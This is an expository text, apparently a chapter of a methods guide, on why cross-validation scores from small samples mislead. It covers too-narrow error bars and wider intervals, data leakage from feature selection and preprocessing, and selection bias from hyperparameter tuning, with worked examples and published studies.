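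That ratio comes from Bates and colleagues' example with 90 cases and 1,000 features. They fitted a lasso-penalized logistic regression to data where even the best possible rule would be wrong 20% of the time. The usual 90% intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals were too short by a factor of √2.65, or about 1.6. This is consistent with the 31% miss rate. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, but if each standard error is 1.6 times too small, it reaches only about one true standard error, and a normally distributed score falls farther than that from its mean 31% of the time.

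Estimating a₂ and a₃ from the data would solve the problem, but Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation provides no unbiased estimate of Var(ē). The difficulty arises in any estimate built from products of pairs of errors. If μ is the expected error, the product of two errors averages μ² plus a₁, a₂ or a₃, depending on the pair. Matching the variance formula requires weights of 1/n, (n/k − 1)/n and (n − n/k)/n. These add up to 1, so the estimate also includes the unknown μ². Any weights that remove μ² no longer match the variance formula.

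If chance shifts all 60 errors in the same direction, a single run looks exactly like a run on a slightly easier or harder problem. To measure the effect of chance, a researcher needs extra information, either from assumptions or from running cross-validation on parts of the data and checking the scores against the rest.

### Building a wider interval

Bates and colleagues check cross-validation by using each fold in turn as a small test set. They call their method "nested cross-validation", but in most machine-learning papers that name means a procedure in which the inner loop chooses hyperparameters and the outer loop scores the result. In their method, the inner loop only produces an ordinary cross-validation score from the other folds, and the outer fold shows how far off that score was. Below, "interval method" means the procedure of Bates and colleagues.

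With k folds, it works as follows:

1. Set one fold aside. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other k − 1 folds and record the average error.
2. Train one model on all of those k − 1 folds and record its average error on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two averages. Call this A.
4. Estimate the noise in the outer fold's average as the variance of its individual errors divided by the number of cases in it. Call this B.
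5. Repeat with every fold in turn, then reshuffle the cases into new folds and start again. Bates and colleagues use 200 reshuffles.
6. Subtract the average of B from the average of A. The result estimates the mean squared error of a cross-validation score.
7. Multiply by (k − 1)/k, because the inner cross-validation had one fold fewer than the full dataset, and take the square root. This is the standard error.

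The inner score differs from the outer fold's average partly because of the inner score's own error, which the researcher wants to know, and partly because of chance in the few cases that make up the outer fold. Those cases played no part in the inner score, so the two errors are uncorrelated and their average squares add up. B measures the part due to chance in the outer fold, so subtracting it leaves the average squared error of cross-validation.

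The method averages A and B over many splits because a single split is almost useless on its own. For example, if the inner cross-validation on 48 patients makes 14 errors (29.2%) and the outer model makes 5 errors on the remaining 12 (41.7%), then A is 0.125² = 0.0156 and B is 0.0221, so A − B is negative. If the averages over many splits were 0.0272 and 0.0172, the difference would be 0.0100. Multiplying by 4/5 gives 0.0080, whose square root is a standard error of 8.9 points. The usual formula gives 5.8 points.

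Even the averages can give implausible values, so the method limits the standard error. It can be no smaller than the usual standard error, which would be correct if all n cases were independent, and no larger than √k times that, which would be correct if the data amounted to a single fold of independent cases. For the sixty patients, these limits are 5.8 and 13.0 points. The interval is centred on the average of all the inner errors, corrected for training-size bias by the extrapolation from two training sizes described earlier. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side.

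In experiments by Bates and colleagues, these intervals had a miss rate much closer to the intended 10%. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals from ten-fold cross-validation missed the trained model's true error, and how wide the new intervals were compared with the usual ones. The last two rows use real data, with the small samples drawn from much larger datasets.

| Data and model | Cases | Features | Usual interval misses | Interval method misses | Relative width |
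|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, logistic regression | 100 | 20 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated, sparse logistic regression | 90 | 1,000 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Simulated, sparse logistic regression | 200 | 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Simulated, lasso | 50 | 500 | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Simulated, lasso | 100 | 500 | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates of US communities, sparse regression | 50 | 99 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
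| Corn or oats from radar images, sparse logistic regression | 50 | 174 | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |

The gain is smaller when there are many cases per feature. For least squares with 20 features, the usual intervals became accurate at about 400 cases. With few cases, neither kind of interval is fully reliable. On the crime data, the interval method still missed 14% of the time, even with intervals nearly three times as wide.

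The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 200 reshuffles, the method needs 3,000 model fits for five folds and 11,000 for ten, according to *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*. The 11,000 fits take about ten seconds on a personal computer for the example with 90 cases, but that many can be impractical for a slow algorithm. For ridge regression and similar methods under squared error, the same paper derives the whole interval from a single fit. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) also uses one fit, for the log loss of a logistic regression.

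For measures that are not averages over cases, the method also needs an estimate of how noisy the outer fold's score is. Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation*, adapted the method to survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. They scored these models by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. They estimated its noise in the outer fold with the infinitesimal jackknife, which measures how much the score would change if each patient counted slightly more or less. The usual intervals missed the true value far too often, especially with more features than patients, and the adapted method restored the promised coverage. For a two-class label the C-index is the AUROC, so the same approach should work there, as long as every outer fold has enough cases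 of both classes.

### Cheaper corrections and a benchmark

A simpler correction, which Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003, starts from repeated random splits. Suppose a researcher makes K splits, each with n₂ of the n cases held out, and the K scores have variance s². The usual squared standard error is s²/K. The corrected version is

SE² = (1/K + n₂/(n − n₂))·s²

The second term does not shrink as the researcher adds splits. With 50 splits that each hold out 20% of the cases, the bracket is 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27 instead of 0.02, which makes the error bar 3.7 times as long. In Varoquaux's simulation with 100 cases, that would lengthen the error bar from ±2.0 points to ±7.3, close to the actual ±8.1. With 30 cases it would give ±12.5 against an actual ±15.3, so the corrected error bar is still somewhat too short in the smallest samples.

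Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared this correction with the interval method and eleven other methods. They used 19 data problems and seven learning algorithms, with samples of 100 to 10,000 cases. For each combination they drew 500 datasets and measured the true error on 100,000 further cases.

For datasets of up to 100 cases, they recommend either the interval method with five folds and at least 25 reshuffles, or conservative-Z. Conservative-Z splits the data in half, scores the algorithm by repeated splitting within each half, and estimates the variance from the difference between the two scores. Because each score uses only half the cases, the variance estimate tends to be too large, which makes the intervals slightly too wide. For larger datasets, they recommend the corrected formula with 10% of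 the cases held out and at least 25 splits, which takes only 25 model fits at the minimum.

Intervals from a single split with 10% held out had decent coverage but were much wider than those from the corrected formula. The usual interval from k-fold cross-validation was narrow, had somewhat low coverage on average, and failed for decision trees.

The benchmark gives only indirect guidance for very small studies, because its smallest datasets have 100 cases. Every method did badly on three problems with extreme outliers or highly correlated features, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues left those problems out of the main comparison. In their limited experiments with tuning, the interval method with only three reshuffles did notably worse for tuned models, especially a neural network.

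### Testing a 13-point gap

Suppose a study reports 85% accuracy from cross-validation on 60 patients (51 correct), and the model then gets 18 of 25 new patients right (72%), which is 13 points lower. If chance alone could easily produce a gap that large, the gap is not evidence that the cross-validation score was biased.

The test result has a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28/25) = 0.090, or 9.0 points. The binomial formula gives 4.6 points for the cross-validation score, which is too small for the reasons above. Multiplying by the factor of 1.6 from the example with 90 cases gives 7.4 points. That factor belongs to another dataset and another model, and serves here only as an illustration. Because the 25 test patients are not among the 60, the two variances add:

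SE of the gap = √(0.074² + 0.090²) = 0.116

The gap is therefore 0.13/0.116 = 1.1 standard errors. If cross-validation were unbiased, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in four.

The result does not depend much on the borrowed factor of 1.6. Replacing it with the smallest and largest relative widths in the table above, 1.21 and 2.82, gives gaps of 1.2 and 0.8 standard errors. Even if the cross-validation score had no noise, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, because 25 test patients are so few. The calculation also leaves out the variation of the model error around the procedure error. Including it would make the standard error slightly larger.

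A gap that chance can explain may still be partly real. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −10 to +36 points, so the data are consistent with a cross-validation score anywhere from 10 points too low to 36 points too high. Wilson's interval for the model's accuracy, based on the test result alone, runs from 52% to 86%, which just includes the reported 85%.

With these sample sizes, the gap would have to reach about 23 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. A larger test set alone would not make a 13-point gap significant, because the 7.4 points of noise in the cross-validation score would remain even with unlimited test patients, and the gap would still be less than 1.8 standard errors. If the study had cross-validated on 200 patients and tested on 100, the same two percentages would be 2.2 standard errors apart, and the gap would be significant.

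## Keeping feature selection and preprocessing inside the training folds

Leakage usually raises a cross-validation score, while chance raises it about as often as it lowers it. Reshuffling the folds does not remove the error caused by leakage. In small studies, leakage often occurs before any classifier is trained, because researchers select features, fill in missing values or rescale measurements on the whole dataset and only then divide the cases into folds.

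### How selection makes noise look predictive

Suppose a study has 60 patients, 30 with a disease and 30 without, and 10,000 features that have nothing to do with the disease. Each feature is independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its averages in the two groups differ only by chance, typically by about 0.26. In the ten features with the largest differences, however, the two groups are about 0.9 apart on average.

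A researcher who keeps those ten features and then runs five-fold cross-validation goes through these steps:

1. Rank all the features using the labels of all 60 patients, and keep the ten that separate these particular patients best.
2. Set aside a fold of 12 patients. They helped to produce the difference of 0.9, and as a random fifth of the sample they show, on average, the same difference as everyone else.
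3. Train a classifier on the other 48 patients. It learns whether each feature runs higher or lower in the diseased group.
4. Score the classifier on the 12 patients, whose features tend to run the same way.
5. Repeat with the other four folds and average the scores.

If the classifier adds up the ten features, reversing the sign of those that are lower in the diseased group, the average totals of the two groups differ by about 9. Within each group, the totals have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. A threshold halfway between the two averages then classifies about 92% of the left-out patients correctly, although accuracy on new patients is 50%.

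The leak is in step 1, where the features are chosen using data from the same patients who are later held out, even though the classifier never trains on the patients it is scored on. If the researcher instead ranks the features again in every round, using only the 48 training patients, the ten best features differ between the classes by about 1.0 among those 48 but by nothing, on average, among the 12 left out. The cross-validated accuracy is then about 50%. Using more folds does not fix the original procedure, because even in leave-one-out cross-validation the left-out patient's data have already been used to choose the features.

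### Tumours and a handful of genes

The standard reference for this error is *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002). Around 2001, several groups had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours almost without error. They used microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample. Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed two of the datasets. One had 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal tissues) with 2,000 genes, and the other had 72 leukaemia samples of two types with 7,129 genes.

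One study compared internal cross-validation, which selects the genes once on all the samples, with external cross-validation, which repeats the selection on the training samples in every round. With genes added one at a time to a linear classifier, the internal leave-one-out error was 6.5% for the colon data and zero for the leukaemia data, using three genes in each case. External ten-fold cross-validation gave errors of about 15% for the colon data and 5% for the leukaemia data.

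They also split the colon samples in half 50 times. Each time, they selected genes and trained a support vector machine on one half, then tested it on the other. The test error was lowest, at 17.5%, with 26 genes, and external cross-validation on the training half gave estimates close to the test error. For a support vector machine trained on all 62 samples, they estimated that internal cross-validation understated the error by 10 to 15 percentage points.

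Shuffling the labels of the colon samples, which removes any real link between the labels and the genes, made the problem clearer. Over 20 shuffles, the internal error averaged close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The external error was between 40% and 45%, compared with the 46% expected from assigning samples to the two classes at random in their true proportions.

A separate test set does not protect against selection bias if its cases were used to select the features. One of the earlier groups selected genes using all the samples, then averaged the test error over 200 random splits. With three genes, it reported an error of 10.7% for the colon data and zero for the leukaemia data, both lower than the external estimates.

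The correction by Ambroise and McLachlan was itself incomplete. To save computing time with the linear classifier, they first reduced the genes to 400 using all the samples, and judged the resulting bias small enough to ignore. Their error rates of 15% and 5% may therefore be slightly too low.

### Simulations from 20 to 1,000 cases

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured how the inflation changes with sample size, after finding that smaller studies of autism reported higher accuracies. They simulated null data, whose features carry no information about the label. Each dataset had 50 features of Gaussian noise, two equally sized classes and 20 to 1,000 cases, so the true accuracy was always 50%. They ran every validation scheme 50 times at each sample size.

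They tested two pipelines. One selected features by recursive elimination, which repeatedly drops the feature that contributes least to a support vector machine, then trained a support vector machine with a curved boundary, tuned over 49 configurations. The other kept the ten features with the largest t-statistics, which measure the difference between the class averages, and trained a logistic regression tuned over 20 configurations. The five schemes differed in which cases they used for selecting features and for tuning.

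| Scheme | Cases used to select features | Cases used to tune | Accuracy on null data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single train/test split | Training cases | Training cases | About 50% |
| "K-fold" | All cases | All cases | Far above 50% in small samples, still above it at 1,000 cases |
| Nested | Training folds | Training folds | About 50% |
| Partly nested, selection outside | All cases | Training folds | Significantly above 50% at every sample size |
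| Partly nested, tuning outside | Training folds | All cases | Significantly above 50% at 56% of sample sizes for the support vector machine and 2% for logistic regression |

Accuracy under the nested scheme and the single split differed significantly from 50% at only 3.5% of the sample sizes, about as often as chance alone would produce. Selecting features on all the cases inflated accuracy far more than tuning on all the cases did. The inflation from tuning is a form of selection bias. Vabalas and colleagues caution that tuning could matter more in pipelines that depend less on feature selection.

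The inflation persists at 1,000 cases because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. By a rough calculation, the ten most extreme of 50 noise features separate the classes by about 1.7 standard errors on average. For the classifier that adds up ten features, this gives an accuracy of about 75% with 60 cases and 57% with 1,000.

With 100 cases, cross-validation scores were more inflated when there were more features to choose from, and recursive elimination inflated them more than the t-test did. A larger tuning grid raised the scores of the support vector machine but not those of logistic regression. The ratio of features to cases was a good guide to the size of the inflation.

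Vabalas and colleagues also simulated data with a real signal by shifting ten of the 50 features by half a standard deviation in one class. No rule can classify new cases from such data with more than about 79% accuracy. Scores from the nested scheme and the single split rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% from roughly 700 cases. The "K-fold" scheme scored significantly higher than the nested one throughout, and often reached 100% below 60 cases. Its scores were less inflated than on null data at every sample size.

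### Why the k-fold result is about the pipeline

Vabalas and colleagues conclude that k-fold cross-validation is biased and cannot control overfitting, but their experiment does not show that dividing cases into k folds causes these problems. In their "K-fold" scheme, they selected features and tuned on all the cases before making the ten folds. Their nested scheme also averaged scores from ten folds but was unbiased; it differed in where the feature selection and tuning happened. A researcher with nothing to tune can avoid the bias in ordinary k-fold cross-validation by repeating the feature selection in every training fold.

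Another of their simulations shows that a single split fails in the same way if features are selected before the split. They generated 50 cases of noise, chose ten features from a pool of 20 to 100 and held out 20% of the cases. When they chose the features using all 50 cases, those features also separated the classes in the held-out cases, and a larger pool made this false separation stronger. When they chose the features using only the training cases, the separation in the held-out cases was no larger than expected by chance.

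Their illustration of tuning bias does not measure what tuning adds. They generated ten cases with two noise features, trained one support vector machine on all ten and another on eight, and scored both on the two cases held out from the second. Over 1,000 repetitions, the first averaged 81% and the second 50%. They attribute the difference to using the validation cases for tuning, but the first classifier had also trained on those cases, so its 81% is a training score, much like the 100% a nearest-neighbour model gets on its own training data. The scheme that tuned on all the cases but selected features inside the folds is better evidence, and its scores were only slightly inflated.

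### The order of steps in each round

Any step that estimates something from the data, even a single average, belongs inside the training folds. *MS-MLB* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing multiple sclerosis from gene activity in blood, fills in missing values, keeps the features that vary most, scales them, selects features using the labels, oversamples the smaller class and then trains the classifier. This order is suitable because scaling and selection need complete columns, and the oversampling method depends on distances between patients, which change with the scale and choice of features.

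| Step | What to learn from the training folds | What to do to the left-out fold |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation | The median of each feature | Fill gaps with the training medians |
| Scaling | The mean and standard deviation of each feature | Subtract the training mean and divide by the training standard deviation |
| Feature selection | The list of features to keep | Keep the same features |
| Oversampling | Extra cases for the smaller class | Nothing |
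| Classifier | The prediction rule | Predict and score |

After cross-validation, the researcher builds the final model by running the same steps once more on all the cases. Selecting features on all 60 patients is correct at that point because the score has already come from the folds. The final list will usually differ from the lists in the folds, and Ambroise and McLachlan expected at most a few genes to overlap when there are thousands to choose from. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) addresses this instability by repeating the selection on many resamples and keeping only features selected in at least 70% of them. The software does this within each outer training fold, so the stability check doesn't use information from the test fold.

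Scaling features with the mean and standard deviation of all the cases usually does little harm. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared leaky and clean versions of five steps on the same splits of eight datasets, with three types of classifier. Scaling on all the cases changed the AUROC by an average of −0.0001. Across the 2,047 datasets in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, no step of this kind raised the AUROC by more than 0.005. But half of those datasets have more than 1,900 cases, and the median number of features is 18, so the finding may not carry over to studies with 60 patients and thousands of features. Moscovich and Rosset showed in 2022 that preprocessing without labels can also bias cross-validation, as *bioLeak* (2026) notes.

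Imputing missing values with medians from all the cases was also harmless in Sharma's tests. With 20% of the values missing at random, it lowered the AUROC by 0.11 points on average, a difference that chance could explain. More complex methods predict each missing value from the other columns. If those columns include the label, the imputed value can leak the left-out case's label into its features.

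Leaks involving imputation have affected published results. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil war. Four of them claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, and all four had leaks. One imputed the training and test data together, two wrongly reused an imputed dataset, and one used proxies for the outcome as features. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their AUROC advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

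**Encoding categories.** Some pipelines replace a category, such as a hospital or a postcode, with the average label of its cases. If the researcher calculates these averages on all the data, each left-out case's label becomes part of that case's own feature. When Sharma added a random category with about five cases per value, this leak raised the AUROC by 2.42 points on average. For logistic regression, the inflation fell from 5.87 points with two cases per value to 0.61 with 50, because each label makes up a smaller share of a larger average. The averages should come from the training folds only, and each training case should also be left out of its own average.

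When one class is rare, researchers often oversample it by copying its cases or creating synthetic ones, so that the classifier gives it more weight. The common method SMOTE places each synthetic case between a real one and one of its near neighbours. Suppose a researcher has 20 diseased and 40 healthy patients and copies every diseased patient once before splitting the records at random into five folds. When a diseased record is in the left-out fold, its twin is in the training folds 81% of the time. A nearest-neighbour model would then find the twin and repeat its label. The researcher should therefore make the folds first and oversample only the training part. The left-out fold then keeps the natural balance of classes, which is also the balance expected when the model is used.

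Sharma measured the effect of copying test cases into the training set by adding 20% of them, with their labels. The AUROC rose by 2.55 points for random forests and 0.65 for logistic regression. Flexible models gain more because they can memorise individual cases.

### Several records from one person

Repeated records from the same person cause the same problem even when no records are copied. In the example of 600 brain-recording segments from 30 people, if the segments are split randomly into five folds, each left-out segment has about 15 of the same person's 19 other segments in its training data. The classifier can then learn to recognise the person and repeat that person's diagnosis.

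A grouped split prevents this by assigning whole people to folds. Each fold would hold all the segments from six people, and the classifier would train on the other 24. The researcher has to assign people to folds first, then run the imputation, scaling and selection within the training groups. If the pipeline involves tuning, the inner folds should also keep each person together. Grouping requires no additional model fits. Baygin and colleagues point out that repeating a split by record many times makes the score more stable but does not make it valid for new people. Leave-one-out has the same fault when each person contributes several records, and leaving out one person at a time fixes it.

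How the model will be used determines which records belong in the same fold. Data from a patient's two eyes should stay together, and testing a model meant for new hospitals requires leaving out whole hospitals. If the model will only predict new recordings from people in its training data, splitting by recording is legitimate. Grouping can make it hard, and sometimes impossible, to balance the classes exactly across folds, especially with few people.

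The effect on scores can be large, as it was for the cell spectra that Beleites and colleagues split by patient and by batch. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) mentions a study that detected pneumonia from chest X-rays and at first had scans of the same patient in both the training and test data. A member of the research community noticed the error, and a later version of the study corrected it.

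### Five leaks in brain-connectivity data

Rosenblatt and colleagues measured the effects of several leaks on the same brain scans. Their features were the strengths of the connections between pairs of 268 brain regions, 35,778 per person. They kept the best 5% and fitted a ridge regression with five-fold cross-validation, repeated 100 times. The score was r, the correlation between predicted and actual values. The table shows how much each leak changed r in a dataset of 424 to 605 young people.

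| Outcome | r without leakage | Features selected on all cases | 20% of people duplicated | Covariates removed on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Matrix reasoning (a test of abstract reasoning) | 0.30 | +0.17 | +0.14 | −0.09 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | +0.47 | +0.28 | −0.06 |

Leakage inflated correlations most when the scans predicted the outcome poorly. The scans could not predict attention problems, but selecting features on all the cases produced a correlation of 0.48, which would look like a real finding. The correlation for age, which the model predicted well without leakage, barely changed. Across four datasets, leaky feature selection raised r by 0.03 to 0.52, with the smallest increase in the largest dataset, which had almost 8,000 children.

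The fourth leak, splitting members of one family between training and test data, had almost no effect, because most participants had no relatives in the data. In a subset of only twins, it raised r by 0.02 to 0.04. The fifth, using all the cases to correct for differences between scanning sites, changed r by 0.01 at most.

In ordinary tabular data, leaky feature selection does less harm. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* reports a negligible effect at typical numbers of features and an average rise in AUROC of 0.018 in the 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten cases. Sharma, who added at least 150 noise features to each dataset, found an average rise of 0.019. In *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers*, a study of fewer than 200 people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, the score for one set of protein measurements rose from 0.737 to 0.773. A rise of that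 size is too small to look suspicious but could change which of several biomarkers appears best.

These averages give little indication of how often researchers make the mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers that reported errors in their own fields, and every one described leakage. The papers identified 294 affected studies in total, across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list at Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. One review on the list found that 23 of 41 genomics papers had used the training and test data together to select features.

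### Leaks that lower the score

Of the leaks Rosenblatt and colleagues studied, only covariate regression fitted to all the cases consistently lowered scores. This step removes the influence of variables such as sex from the data. A likely reason for the drop is that the regression leaves no relation between the adjusted features and the covariate across the whole dataset. If the training cases happen to show a slight positive relation, the left-out cases must show a negative one. When the covariate is also related to the outcome, a model that learns the pattern in the training cases will tend to be wrong about the left-out ones. A similar dependence between training and left-out cases can push leave-one-out scores below chance.

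In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, chaining several preprocessing steps on all the data lowered the AUROC by 0.007. A cross-validation score below the test result therefore doesn't prove that the pipeline was free of leakage.

In small samples, the effect of a leak on any one study is hard to predict. When Rosenblatt and colleagues drew samples of 100 people from their largest dataset, splitting families across the folds changed r for matrix reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. Much of this variation is probably noise, since keeping families together also changes which people are in each fold.

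### Testing a pipeline with shuffled labels

A researcher can check for leaks by shuffling the labels, rerunning the whole pipeline, and repeating this many times, as Ambroise and McLachlan did with the colon samples. If there is no leak, the average score should be close to chance. The shuffling has to come before feature selection, because choosing features with the true labels would hide the leak.

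When each person contributes several records, the researcher has to shuffle the labels by person, so that all of one person's records share one label. Shuffling record by record would give a person's records unrelated labels, so recognising the person would no longer help the classifier and the permutation test would miss the leak.

The label-shuffling test cannot detect features that would not be available when the model is used. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted high blood pressure using a feature that recorded whether the patient took drugs for it. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between that feature and the diagnosis along with every legitimate link, so the score falls to chance and the pipeline appears clean. Finding this kind of leak requires knowing how the data were produced.

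## Tuning hyperparameters and reporting the winning score

A researcher can keep every preprocessing step inside the training folds and still report a score that is too high, because the best score among several configurations is partly due to luck. The size of this selection bias depends mainly on the number of cases, the number of configurations and how differently the configurations behave.

### Twenty equally good configurations

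Suppose a researcher has 50 cases and compares 20 configurations, all of which are truly 70% accurate. By the binomial formula, each score has a standard error of 6.5 points. If the 20 scores are independent, the best averages about 82%. If they correlate at 0.75, it averages about 76%. In both cases, the winning configuration is still 70% accurate on new cases.

Both figures come from the same approximation, which treats the scores as normally distributed:

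expected winning score = p + c·σ·√(1 − ρ)

Here p is the true accuracy, ρ is the correlation between any two scores, and c is the average maximum of a set of independent standard normal values, one per configuration. With 20 configurations, c is 1.87, so the bias is 1.87 × 6.5 = 12.1 points if the scores are independent and half that if their correlation is 0.75.

The correlation ρ determines how much of the luck in the 20 scores is shared. An unusually easy sample of patients raises all the scores together, but this shared luck averages out to zero over many studies. The rest of the luck is specific to each configuration, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), and picking the highest score favours configurations that had more of it. Scores from the same cases usually correlate strongly, since most configurations misclassify the same difficult patients.

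The table shows the average excess of the winning score over the true 70%, in percentage points.

| Configurations | 50 cases, independent scores | 50 cases, correlation 0.75 | 200 cases, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 16.3 | 8.1 | 4.1 |

Quadrupling the number of cases halves the bias in the winning score. Trying more configurations increases the bias, but each one adds less than the last, so going from 20 to 100 raises it by only about a third. The number of configurations should include everything the researcher compared on the same cases, such as different algorithms or ways of imputing missing values.

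The bias does not require equally good configurations. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, give a short proof from Jensen's inequality. If configuration i has true accuracy μᵢ and an unbiased score sᵢ, then

E[max sᵢ] ≥ max E[sᵢ] = max μᵢ

The winning score is, on average, at least as high as the accuracy of the best configuration. If the researcher picked a configuration that is not truly the best, the winning score overstates that configuration's accuracy by even more.

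Selection bias is largest when the configurations are about equally accurate, which is also when the choice between them matters least. With 50 cases and two configurations that are both 70% accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, the winning score averages 71.8%. If one of them is instead 80% accurate, it wins almost every time, and the winning score averages 80.0%, its true accuracy.

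Tsamardinos and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the bias in AUROC was often between 5% and 10% on real datasets with fewer than 100 cases.

### Tuning on 6,000 features of noise

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured selection bias in simulated data resembling a small microarray study. Each of their null datasets had 40 cases, 20 per class, and 6,000 features that carried no information about the class. They generated at least 1,000 datasets per simulation and tuned two kinds of classifier.

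The first classifier, shrunken centroids, pulls both class averages towards the overall average, then assigns each case to the class with the nearest average. Its hyperparameter sets the strength of the pull, and Varma and Simon chose the value with the lowest ten-fold cross-validation error. The second was a support vector machine with two hyperparameters, which they chose from a grid by leave-one-out cross-validation. In every round they selected its three features using only the 39 training cases, so feature selection leaked no information from the held-out case. They then trained each tuned classifier on all 40 cases and measured its true error on 20,000 new ones.

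| Classifier | Data | Estimate | Mean estimated error | Mean true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | Null | Winning score | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | Null | Winning score | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Shrunken centroids | Null | Nested | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | Ten informative features | Nested | 35.3% | 32.0% |

The winning scores were too optimistic by 12.2 and 8.3 percentage points on average. With 40 cases and a true error of 50%, one standard error is 7.9 points, so these biases are about what the formula gives for ten and four independent configurations. The grid for the support vector machine was much larger, with one hyperparameter varying by a factor of about a million and the other by about 260,000. But neighbouring settings make nearly the same predictions, so a large grid can behave like a few independent configurations.

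A single study's estimate can be off by much more than the average bias. For shrunken centroids, the winning score put the error below 30% in 18.5% of the null datasets, which would look like a useful classifier. For the support vector machine, the paper gives this share as 38% in the abstract and 22.2% in the results table. The 22.2% is almost certainly correct, because the true error on null data is 50%, so any estimate below 30% is more than 20 points too low, and the same table lists a bias of more than 20 points in only 25.3% of the datasets.

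Varma and Simon obtained the nested estimates by leaving out one case, tuning the classifier on the other 39, predicting the left-out case, and repeating this for all 40. This removed the optimism, but the estimated errors were somewhat too high. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to training on 39 cases instead of 40. That cannot explain the estimated error of 54.2% on null data, where a classifier has nothing to learn and its true error is 50% with any number of cases. A more likely cause is the shift in class balance that leave-one-out produces, which can push accuracy below chance.

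Training on one fewer case is also a poor explanation for the 3.3-point excess on the data with ten informative features. If error follows a learning curve of the form a + b/n, a 3.3-point rise from 40 cases to 39 would imply that error with 40 cases is 129 points higher than with unlimited data, which is impossible.

### When more tuning makes the model worse

Selection bias makes a score misleading, but a noisy score can also lead the researcher to choose a worse model. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, using a simulated problem with two features and two classes, where the best possible rule is wrong about 12.4% of the time. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each and fitted kernel ridge regression, a penalised method that can draw curved boundaries between classes. Its three hyperparameters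 were the strength of the penalty and a separate scale for each feature.

An optimiser adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the squared error in four-fold cross-validation. Averaged over the 1,000 datasets, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout the search. The true error also fell at first, but after about 30 to 40 steps it began to rise slowly. In one dataset, which Cawley and Talbot plot separately, the rise was considerably larger. The later steps were fitting the hyperparameters to chance features of the 64 cases. The method was adequate, since it reached an error of 12.5% when they trained it on 4,096 cases and tuned it on the true error.

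A score used only to choose a configuration does not have to be unbiased, because a bias that is the same for every configuration does not change which one scores best. Noise is more harmful because it moves the apparent optimum from sample to sample. Cawley and Talbot trained on a fixed set of 256 cases and tuned on 100 validation sets of 64 cases each. The resulting classifiers ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With validation sets of 256 cases, the chosen hyperparameters were much closer to the true optimum.

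Tuning more hyperparameters can lower the leave-one-out error but raise the test error. A study of 13 benchmark datasets compared a simple kernel, which has one scale for all the features, with a flexible one that has a scale for each feature. The flexible kernel includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. It had the lower leave-one-out error on 11 of the datasets, but its test error was higher on eight of those 11. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training cases and 13 features, the flexible kernel reduced the leave-one-out squared error from 42.6 to 37.0 but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. It had 14 hyperparameters to tune, and the simple kernel had two.

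To reduce overfitting during tuning, Cawley and Talbot suggest penalising extreme hyperparameter values, stopping the search early, averaging over several good configurations, or tuning fewer hyperparameters. For very small datasets they prefer to avoid tuning, either by averaging over all plausible hyperparameter values in a Bayesian model or by using a method such as a random forest.

### Evaluation protocols with hidden tuning

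Selection bias can also enter a study that seems to separate tuning from scoring. In one protocol that Cawley and Talbot examined, a researcher tunes the hyperparameters once on all the data, perhaps in a preliminary study, then fixes them and runs an ordinary cross-validation, so every left-out case has already influenced the hyperparameters. On the 13 benchmarks, using kernel ridge regression with only two hyperparameters, the estimated error was 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points lower than when they repeated the tuning in every training fold. The largest difference was on a breast-cancer dataset, where the error was estimated at 26.3% instead of 27.5%.

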